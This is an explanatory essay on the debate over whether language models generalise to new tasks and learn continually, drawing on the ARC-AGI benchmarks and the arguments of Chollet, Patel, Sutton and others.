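# Do language models generalise to new tasks and learn on the fly? The debate and the evidence from ARC-AGI

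## What generalisation, learning on the fly and an ARC puzzle are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Critics have long said that these models fail on tasks unlike anything in their training, and that they cannot go on learning once training ends. The best-known evidence on the first claim comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests that also bears, less directly, on the second. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first test in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series.

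### Weights and the context window

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true continuation more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, says that this first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process billions or trillions of examples. The model can then recite many facts that nobody entered by hand, because facts help it predict text.

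In the next stage, post-training, developers train the network further on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can assign the rewards. Much recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

After that the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, mostly for practical reasons. Training needs far more hardware than answering a question. Developers also alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications, and if its weights changed with every conversation, it would soon differ from the model that passed. One set of weights usually serves many customers, so anything it absorbed from one could appear in its answers to another. Training a network on new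 material can also erase some of its older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers still often fine-tune a model after release or connect it to a database of recent facts. The company decides on and carries out these updates, which do not happen automatically when people use the model.

The input does change during use. The context window is all the text, images and notes that a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, compares it to working memory and gives the current maximum as a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window holds the user's messages, documents, search results, and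 the model's own replies and reasoning. With each new message, the software sends all of this through the model again, because the weights hold no record of the conversation.

Software can work around the limits of the context window in two ways. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise everything so far and replace the original with the summary, which is known as compaction. It can also save notes between conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes it down. When the user starts a new conversation on Thursday, the software adds the note to the context before the user's first message. The model then behaves as though it remembered the preference, although its weights have not changed.

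### Solving something new, and being better at it the next day

Suppose a new employee at a shipping firm meets a customs problem on Monday that nobody has prepared her for, and works it out. On Tuesday she handles a similar problem in half the time. Solving the unfamiliar problem and getting faster at the next one are separable, though people would ordinarily describe both by calling her a quick learner.

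On Monday she generalised, meaning that she did well on a case that differed from those she had learned from. On Tuesday she still had some of what she had learned the day before. A colleague with no memory of the previous day could solve the same problem from scratch every morning and never get faster. Another colleague might improve steadily at routine paperwork for years and still be unable to handle an unusual case. Whether a language model can solve a task unlike its training data is therefore a separate question from whether it keeps what it learns by doing so. Keeping what one learns, and continuing to add to it without losing what was there before, is called continual learning.

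Generalisation also comes in degrees. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced ARC, distinguishes local from broad generalisation. A program that trains on some levels of a video game and then plays other levels of the same game generalises locally. To generalise broadly, it would have to learn a related game that has new gameplay and that its developers had not known about either. Chollet designed ARC to test broad generalisation. A task is novel in this sense if neither the system nor its designers had encountered its solution beforehand.

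People use "learning on the fly" to mean both learning within a conversation and retaining what was learned afterwards. If a prompt contains three worked examples of an unfamiliar conversion, a model can often carry out a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model improves at a task from examples or experience in the context window, with no change to its weights. The improvement is lost when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. In their ARC paper *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) use "skill acquisition" to mean inferring a rule within a single puzzle, and they say explicitly that the term does not cover continual learning.

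### The grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle of the 2019 type consists of coloured grids. Each grid measures between 1 by 1 and 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, 3.3 on average, each made up of an input grid and an output grid. One unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then receives a test input, occasionally two or three, and has to construct the whole output grid, including choosing its size. Only an exact match counts. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test input, and the competitions now allow two.

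The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s that also avoids language and facts about the world. It does assume what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people acquire very early. This includes knowing that a patch of colour can be an object and persist when something covers part of it, that things can move towards a goal, how to count to about ten, what symmetry is, and what it means for one thing to be inside another. People wrote the puzzles by hand. Chollet was wary of generating them with a program, because anyone who worked out how that program operated could then solve all of them.

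ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a puzzle small enough to print in full. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 can be read as the background.

```
          input     output

pair 1    1 0       1 1
          0 0       1 1

pair 2    0 0       4 4
          4 0       4 4

pair 3    0 0       6 6
          6 0       6 6

test      0 0        ?
          0 8
```

Someone who looked only at pair 1 might guess that the rule is "copy the top-left cell everywhere". That gives the right output there. In pair 2, though, the top-left cell is background, so the rule would produce an empty grid, and the actual output is full of 4s. The guess is dead. What all three pairs have in common is a single coloured cell whose colour spreads over the whole grid. In the test input the coloured cell is an 8, so the answer is

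```
8 8
8 8
```

and a grid with three 8s and one 0 would score nothing.

More than one rule fits the demonstrations, even in this toy puzzle. The coloured cell is in the left-hand column in all three, so "fill the grid with the colour you find in the left-hand column" fits every pair. On the test input, that rule wrongly gives an empty grid. A person passes over it because it is needlessly complicated, and ARC relies on solvers having a preference for simpler rules. "Fill the grid with the highest number" also fits every pair and gives the right answer on the test input, but the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, and a person looking at the coloured picture would never think of that rule.

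Models do come up with rules like that. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, an easier collection of puzzles in the same format, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. In one puzzle the intended rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the colours that occur least often, sorting them by code number and taking the second smallest. Its grid was correct, and the researchers label such rules "correct-unintended". So a correct grid shows that a solver found some rule that works on this input, but not necessarily the one the puzzle's designer intended.

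### Why most of the scores that matter come from hidden tasks

A puzzle can only test generalisation if it is new to the solver. Chollet also required it to be new to the solver's developers, which he calls developer-aware generalisation. A developer who can read the tasks can solve them and write the solutions into the program, and the score would then measure the developer's ability instead of the program's. Language models may also have been trained on the puzzles, because their training data includes text from the web, where published puzzles end up.

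ARC Prize therefore divides its tasks into sets. Anyone can download the public ones. The private set is used to rank entries in the prize competitions, and only a very small number of trusted parties have access to it. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which ARC Prize cannot run on its own machines, so it has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any of the data but acknowledges that some leakage over time is still possible, which is why the set is called "semi-private".

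| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

The figures for the first version come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page, which dates the semi-private set to mid-2024. The figures for the second come from the guide with the small puzzle. The figures for the third come from the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which counts whole games.

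Even a closely guarded test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Every ARC competition from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them in that time. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, because entrants can change their program and see whether the score goes up. This is one reason ARC Prize keeps releasing new versions.

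Results on public tasks need even more caution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and warns that two of the models it tested came out after the games, which may have been in their training data. It is also unclear how to convert a public score on ARC-AGI-3 into a hidden one. The technical report describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

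Keeping a task secret stops a model from memorising it, but the task can still closely resemble many public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately gave the hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games.

### The three versions

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, uses the puzzle format above, usually with one main transformation to find. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder by combining several that interact or making each step depend on the result of the last. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), these games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals.

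The change of format affects whether the benchmark tests a model's ability to keep what it learns. In official tests on the two puzzle versions, a model receives a task and returns a grid, and the score doesn't measure whether solving one puzzle helped it with the next. The games of ARC-AGI-3 have several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a player has to keep using what it learned, at least until the game is over.

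### What people disagree about

One camp holds that language models do not generalise to new tasks as people do. On this view, models perform well on the kinds of tasks their training covered, and that coverage is now so wide that it is easy to mistake for generalisation. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that the models' reasoning remains tied to their knowledge of a domain, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in that way.

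Another criticism, independent of the previous one, is that models don't retain what they learn during use. Even when a model copes well with an unfamiliar problem, its weights don't change, and critics doubt that lasting skill can come from anything else. Chollet has made this criticism too. The ARC Prize guide quotes him calling chatbots such as ChatGPT "basically frozen at inference time", meaning while they are being used.

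Others disagree with both views and hold that current models already generalise and learn enough. They point to problems that models have solved and that the models' developers had never seen. They add that extended reasoning, a long context window and saved notes together provide most of what people want from learning, even if the weights don't change.

Much of the debate is about how to interpret the ARC scores, which depends on how new the tasks were to models that may have trained on many similar puzzles. People also disagree about whether a model that consults its notes has learned anything, a dispute that is partly about what "learning" means and partly about what works. If the model hasn't learned, the question is whether developers can let its weights change during use without damaging its existing abilities. Some critics think all of these questions are misdirected, because a system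 without a body or senses lacks the kind of experience from which people learn to deal with new things.

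## The case that language models do not generalise to new tasks

Chollet made the critics' argument before ChatGPT existed, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, using game-playing programs as examples. One was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. The program could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet concluded that a system can be extremely good at a task and still handle very little outside it.

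### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argued that developers can give a system skill in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or they can supply so much training data that the system seldom meets a situation far from one it has already seen. To show how simple the second kind of system can be, he described a lookup table that stores many situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. A video game can generate unlimited data, so a table like this could in principle reach any level of play. More data would fill the gaps between stored situations, but the table would get no better at handling situations unlike any of them. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table, though he allowed that later ones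 might generalise more strongly.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, which makes it easy to misjudge machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn other things. A chess program may play well using methods that work only for chess. Chollet used the same point to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He attributed the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers, who could have worked on many other problems. He wrote that a task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine only if it consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

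### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His full formula also weights each task by its importance and each course of training by its probability. Without those weights it is

```
                  skill × generalisation difficulty
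intelligence  =  -----------------------------------   averaged over tasks
                        priors + experience
```

The terms other than skill come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, L(S) its length, and L(S | X) the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input.

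- Priors are (L(S) − L(S | start)) / L(S), where "start" is the system before training. This is the share of the solution that the system has from the outset.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies, divided by L(S). It includes only what is new to the system at each step, so repetition costs a fast learner nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is L(S | start, fit) / L(S), where "fit" is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. It is high when doing well in training leaves a system far from doing well afterwards.

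Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule gets −0.1 wrong, while a longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet therefore didn't expect that picking the simplest rule that fits the demonstrations would be enough to solve ARC.

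Now take two systems that learn an unfamiliar board game and both end up winning 80% of their matches. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.0 | 0.18 |

A and B would tie in a league table, but on Chollet's measure A is more than five times as intelligent. B's developers gave it a good deal of knowledge about games of this kind, which lowers its score in two ways, because it raises the priors and reduces how far B has to generalise. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely lowers the score, so a language model would lose very little for having read about medieval history before it solved a grid puzzle.

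Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet listed ARC's failure to quantify generalisation difficulty among its weaknesses. ARC deals with priors by assuming only core knowledge, and he recommended against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors, which language models plainly have. Their ARC scores are therefore informative about their skill on unfamiliar puzzles, but leave most of the denominator unknown.

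*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this to support Chollet's definition of intelligence. But the survey compares accuracy with cost, while Chollet's formula counts information. A system that is cheap to run could still have needed an enormous amount of training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but does not think that all intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself offered the definition as a useful target for research and said that others might be equally valid.

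### A store of programs

Chollet applied a similar picture to language models in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023). He began with word2vec, a 2013 program that represents each word as a vector, or long list of numbers, so that words that often occur together have similar vectors. Its developers noticed that subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gave "queen". The same step worked for other male nouns, so word2vec had learned a small reusable operation that nobody had trained it to perform.

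On this account, a language model contains millions of such operations, most of them far more complicated. One might rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Chollet calls these operations vector programs and compares the model to a database of them. The words "rewrite this in the style of" act as a search query that finds the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

These programs form a continuous range, unlike the separate entries in an ordinary database. A slightly different prompt retrieves a slightly different program, and the model can also produce something in between two things it has stored, which is called interpolation. Chollet claims that language models get their results by interpolating between things they already have. He says this can produce generalisation as well as confident falsehoods, so he does not claim that the models only repeat their training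 data.

He cited prompt engineering as evidence, meaning that users try different wordings until a model does what they want. He thought a system that understood the request would not need this search, since "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same task. This evidence is rather weak, because people also give different answers when a survey changes its wording. He also described the database comparison as only one mental model among several. It explains why a model might do well on tasks near its training data and badly elsewhere, but it does not define how near a task must be.

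### Two kinds of abstraction

The database picture rests on a distinction between two kinds of similarity. Things can be alike to some degree, as in perception, or share an exact structure, as in computer programs. A photograph of a cat with a few altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat, and the average of many cats still looks like a cat. But if a program reports whether a row of digits contains an even or an odd number of 1s, two rows that differ in a single digit can have opposite answers. Knowing the answers for many similar rows doesn't help without the procedure, which is to count the 1s.

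Chollet calls these type 1 and type 2 abstraction in his talks. He regards neural networks as very good at the first and poor at the second, and thinks people combine them. A chess player, for example, sees at a glance which moves look promising and then works through them one at a time.

He therefore expected scaling alone to fail. A larger model trained on more data would hold more vector programs and interpolate between them more smoothly, but solving a puzzle with a new rule requires an exact combination of steps that may not lie between any of those programs. Early scores were consistent with this view. By his account, models went from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while improving enormously at almost everything else.

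He thought program search, also called program synthesis, would work. His 2019 sketch of an ARC solver starts with a special programming language whose basic operations express core knowledge. For the small colour-spreading puzzle described earlier, the operations might include "find the coloured cell" and "fill the grid with this colour". The solver generates many candidate programs, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into its output, ranks them by simplicity or by how likely they seem, and runs the best three on the test input.

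There are too many candidate programs to try them all. With 100 basic operations there are 10,000 programs of two steps but ten million billion of eight, so a solver needs some way to choose which to try. Neural networks could guide that choice. *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, an article in The Decoder, summarises a 2025 talk in which Chollet described a system that works more like a human programmer. As it solves problems, it finds new reusable pieces, adds them to a library and, according to The Decoder, improves its intuition for assembling them. Chollet founded a company, Ndea, to build it.

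### How Chollet's view changed

Chollet helped launch the ARC Prize in June 2024 and gave a long interview about it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked several times why the best language model would not master ARC within a year. According to a forum post on the interview, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast*, Chollet called this an empirical question but doubted that approaches based on scaling language models would manage it, because they had reached a plateau. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quotes him as also saying on the podcast that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

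Six months later OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet publicly changed his mind the same day. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to novel tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He did not call o3 AGI. He said that month that people would know AGI had arrived when they found it impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

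After o3, Chollet narrowed his criticism. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pre-training had plateaued on true generalisation. This leaves room for progress from what he calls test-time adaptation, which is what a model does once it is given a task. It covers long reasoning, search and brief retraining on the task's own examples.

In the ARC Prize report of January 2026, Chollet and colleagues explained o3 and its successors in terms of his earlier view. They described a written chain of reasoning as a program in natural language, which the model revises as it checks its own work. They considered the invention of such reasoning as important as that of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They granted the models "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but thought this reasoning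 works only where the model already knows enough about the broader domain. In their view, existing methods could reliably automate a task if the training data covered it well and something could check the answers. For other tasks, they thought the field needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

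When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, frontier models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI. In a Hacker News discussion that intenex started, one commenter cites a February post by Chollet. In that post, he expected models to saturate the test in about a year and said scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it directly.

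About six months later, on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of ARC Prize's two test setups and 99.9% in the other. Commenters in the thread that intenex started quote Chollet as responding that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would challenge views that people had formed by using earlier models. He was referring to how soon a model would master ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but gives no new date.

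His foundation, ARC Prize, was more reserved about the result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

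### Marcus, Sutskever and Mitchell

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, agrees with Chollet that pattern-matching needs help from something more like a computer program. He has long argued for systems that build symbolic models of the world, in which explicit rules describe explicit objects. While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were and which moves would change them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". The notes show that the model uses symbols to keep track of a game, but not that its internal workings are symbolic. Marcus also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

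Marcus disagrees with Chollet mainly about what remains to be shown. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also has a stricter standard for AGI. Earlier in the year, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) endorsed the Google DeepMind chief's requirement that a system match every human cognitive ability, including the ability to devise something like general relativity. He predicted that nobody would build such a system this decade.

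Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did much to make scaling work, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a student who did well after only 100 hours would have the better career. This is close to Chollet's point that extensive training can produce skill without the ability to generalise. However, Sutskever treats poor generalisation as an unsolved problem in how networks learn and does not propose program search as the solution.

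Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction in people and machines, puts less weight on whether a system can solve ever harder puzzles. When models had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's foundation moved on to more difficult tests, but Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, returned to ARC-AGI-1 to ask whether a model that infers the right rule can also use it in closely related applications. Someone who has grasped "fill the grid with the colour of the marked cell" should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. This version of the criticism predicts that models that already score well will struggle to reuse the rules they find.

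### Which of these claims could fail

Chollet's prediction about scaling was testable, but whether it held depends on what he meant by scaling. If he meant training larger models to predict text, he was right about GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and in 2025 he could still cite GPT-4.5 as far behind people on ARC. If he meant anything built on a language model, o3 proved him wrong within six months. He can reasonably say that o3's long reasoning is a form of program search, but it isn't the form he expected. In 2019 he thought a solver would need core knowledge written by hand into a special programming language, a subproblem he called critical to progress towards general AI. The commercial models that later did well reason in ordinary words instead.

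The claim that reasoning depends on knowledge coverage is harder to test. It predicts failure wherever a model's training has not covered the domain, so a test requires someone to say in advance which domains those are. Otherwise any success or failure can be explained afterwards by what the training covered, and no result could count against the claim. ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to a proper test, since its designers tried to make the hidden games unlike anything public. The first scores fitted the claim and Astra's do not, unless companies had by then trained their models on enough similar games. They may have, but showing this would take evidence about the training. Chollet's own remarks in early 2026 can be used to support either side. If companies can raise scores quickly by targeting the test, then a quick rise is at least partly a sign of preparation.

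Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that models would go on needing many more actions than people to work out a new game, even when they eventually solved it. This has proved wrong for frontier models. The foundation says that they generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's mechanics, although the prediction still holds for brute-force approaches. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In terms of the 2019 formula, this result concerns experience within the game. It doesn't show how much Astra owed to its priors, meaning what it had absorbed before the game began. A critic could attribute Astra's entire advantage to those priors, but nobody knows how to measure them, so the formula can't be used to prove or disprove that claim.

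Another complaint is that ARC Prize produces a harder test each time a model passes the last one. Chollet's answer about chess does not work here, because chess was never meant to test the learning of new tasks and he designed ARC to do so. In 2019 he suggested that a program that scored at human level on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative and said that ARC might turn out to have unintelligent shortcuts. So when a model passes, he has to either accept that it can learn new tasks to some degree or show what was wrong with the test. He accepted o3's result as genuine adaptation, and a year later he and his colleagues argued that models were overfitting to the ARC format.

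His criterion for AGI has at least stayed the same since December 2024. It would be met if designers searched hard for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but difficult for AI, and found none. But it has no deadline, and a single such task means it has not been met. This makes it a poor guide to how well present models generalise, because a model could solve many new problems and still fail at one thing most people find easy.

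## The case that models cannot learn from experience in use

A model could solve every unfamiliar puzzle it was given and still be no better at its job after six months. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Chollet and Sutskever, is the best-known person to make this complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

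### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Patel's (2025) argument grew out of trying to use models for his podcast. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short tasks, which have text as both input and output. He allowed that a model might start out better than the average person, but his human editors had become extremely good over time because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and worked out what he wanted. He concluded that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

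The models did improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first four or so paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the result. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In his example, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives these instructions to the next pupil, who has never played before and must perform Charlie Parker from them. No pupil would learn to play this way, however much the teacher refined the instructions. Patel thought users were in the teacher's position because all they could do for a model was improve its instructions.

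He therefore expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, even if companies kept collecting data about every office task. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

### Four different complaints

"Models can't learn on the job" can mean several things. It can mean that they have no lasting memory, though memory alone would not be enough, since a pupil could remember every saxophone lesson and play no better. It can mean that they don't get better with practice. It can also mean that they learn too little from a given amount of data (poor sample efficiency), so a model might improve with practice but need a million attempts where a person needs ten. Finally, it can mean that they don't learn from the results of their own actions, even if they learn quickly and permanently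 from examples that people show them.

While Patel concentrates on memory, practice and sample efficiency, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, focuses on the consequences of actions. He and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, published a milder version of his view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025).

| Complaint | What would count against it | Who makes it |
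|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | A model uses in March what a user told it in January | Patel; Silver and Sutton |
| No improvement with practice | Its work for one employer gets better month after month | Patel |
| Poor sample efficiency | It reaches a person's level from a person's amount of experience | Patel, more fully in 2026 |
| No learning from consequences | An unexpected result changes its behaviour lastingly | Sutton; Silver and Sutton, of most current systems |

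In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the sample efficiency of people and models. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This comparison counts only words, and people also learn from what they see and touch. He also notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

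In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel grants that models learn efficiently from what is in the context window, but says this learning is temporary. Lasting learning requires changing the weights, which on his account takes far more data than one workplace produces.

### Sutton on goals and surprise

Sutton objects to how language models learn. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they "are about mimicking people". Training on text teaches a model what a person would say in a situation but, in his view, not what would happen next.

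To learn while it works, a system needs a way to tell whether it has just done the right thing. A chess program has one, because it wins or loses. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation has no goal, so no reply counts as right and nothing that follows can correct it. A prediction could also provide a check, because events show whether it was true. Patel pointed out that a model will predict what the user will say next if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said that if the user then said something different, the model would not be surprised, meaning it would not change in response.

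His alternative is a system that receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards and keeps adjusting its actions to get more reward. Rewards can be rare, so the system also learns to estimate how well things are going. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a rook and now puts it at 70% (the numbers are invented). The game isn't over, so it has received no reward, but the change in its estimate provides a learning signal straight away:

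```
signal = reward + new estimate − old estimate
       =   0    +     0.7      −     0.5      =  0.2
```

The positive signal makes the program more likely to make that kind of move. Sutton invented this method, which is called temporal-difference learning. He thinks it could also work for someone who founds a company and may wait ten years for the payoff, because each sign of progress raises the estimate.

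He also argues that no amount of prior training will be enough, because the world is too large for anyone to put all of it into a system in advance. He calls this the big world hypothesis. An employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients, including what they like rather than what the average person likes. A system that learned continually would store this knowledge in its weights.

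Sutton's description fits pre-training much better than post-training, in which models do learn from results. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought a system could learn about consequences in the physical world only by experiencing them. Programming falls somewhere in between. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else, which looks a lot like reacting to a surprise, but it normally loses what it learned when the session ends. If Sutton's claim is only that consequences don't change the weights of a released model, he is right about how people normally use these systems.

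Patel also challenged Sutton on imitation. Sutton said that animals learn by trial and error, and that infants wave their hands about with no target to copy. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to more basic kinds of learning. Patel later wrote that he differed from Sutton mainly in seeing imitation as continuous with learning from experience and complementary to it. If Patel is right, a language model could be a good starting point for a system that learns continually.

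Unlike Patel, Sutton connects his criticism that models cannot learn in use to the criticism that they generalise badly. He says that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work on other problems. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked. He regards catastrophic forgetting as another case of bad generalisation, because training on one thing has harmed performance on another. Strong evidence that models generalise would therefore weaken Sutton's argument but not Patel's.

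### The milder version

In their paper, published five months before the interview, Silver and Sutton were considerably more hopeful about existing methods. They wrote that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, was already good enough to build agents that learn from experience. Their example was AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with software that checked them.

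Silver and Sutton objected mainly to where the rewards usually come from. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the model learns what experts approve of and can't discover better recipes that they would fail to recognise. If someone eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the model learns from the result. A fitness assistant could likewise learn from a person's heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton also complained that little or nothing usually carries over from one conversation to the next, so a model can't adapt over months as a teacher or doctor would.

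In the interview, Sutton said that language models make no changes in response to what happens. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the paper. According to the footnote, a reinforcement learning system may adapt by any means, including adapting in context to feedback from its environment. By that definition, a coding agent that reads an error message and changes its approach is learning.

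### Saving notes

One reply to Patel is that models can save notes and summaries, but he had already answered it in 2025. He found that after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condensed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to be even less reliable outside software engineering, which consists largely of text. In 2026 Patel still doubted that a model could build up new skills by passing itself notes, and he repeated the saxophone comparison.

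Notes deal with part of his complaint, because they give a model a lasting memory, even if it is outside the weights. The Claude Code example shows a bad summary, and a better one would have included the reason. The saxophone comparison is more convincing for skills that nobody can put into words, but it assumes that every pupil is a beginner. A language model has already read a huge amount of edited prose, so it may only need to know what a particular client likes. It is harder to say whether notes can give it an ability it doesn't already have.

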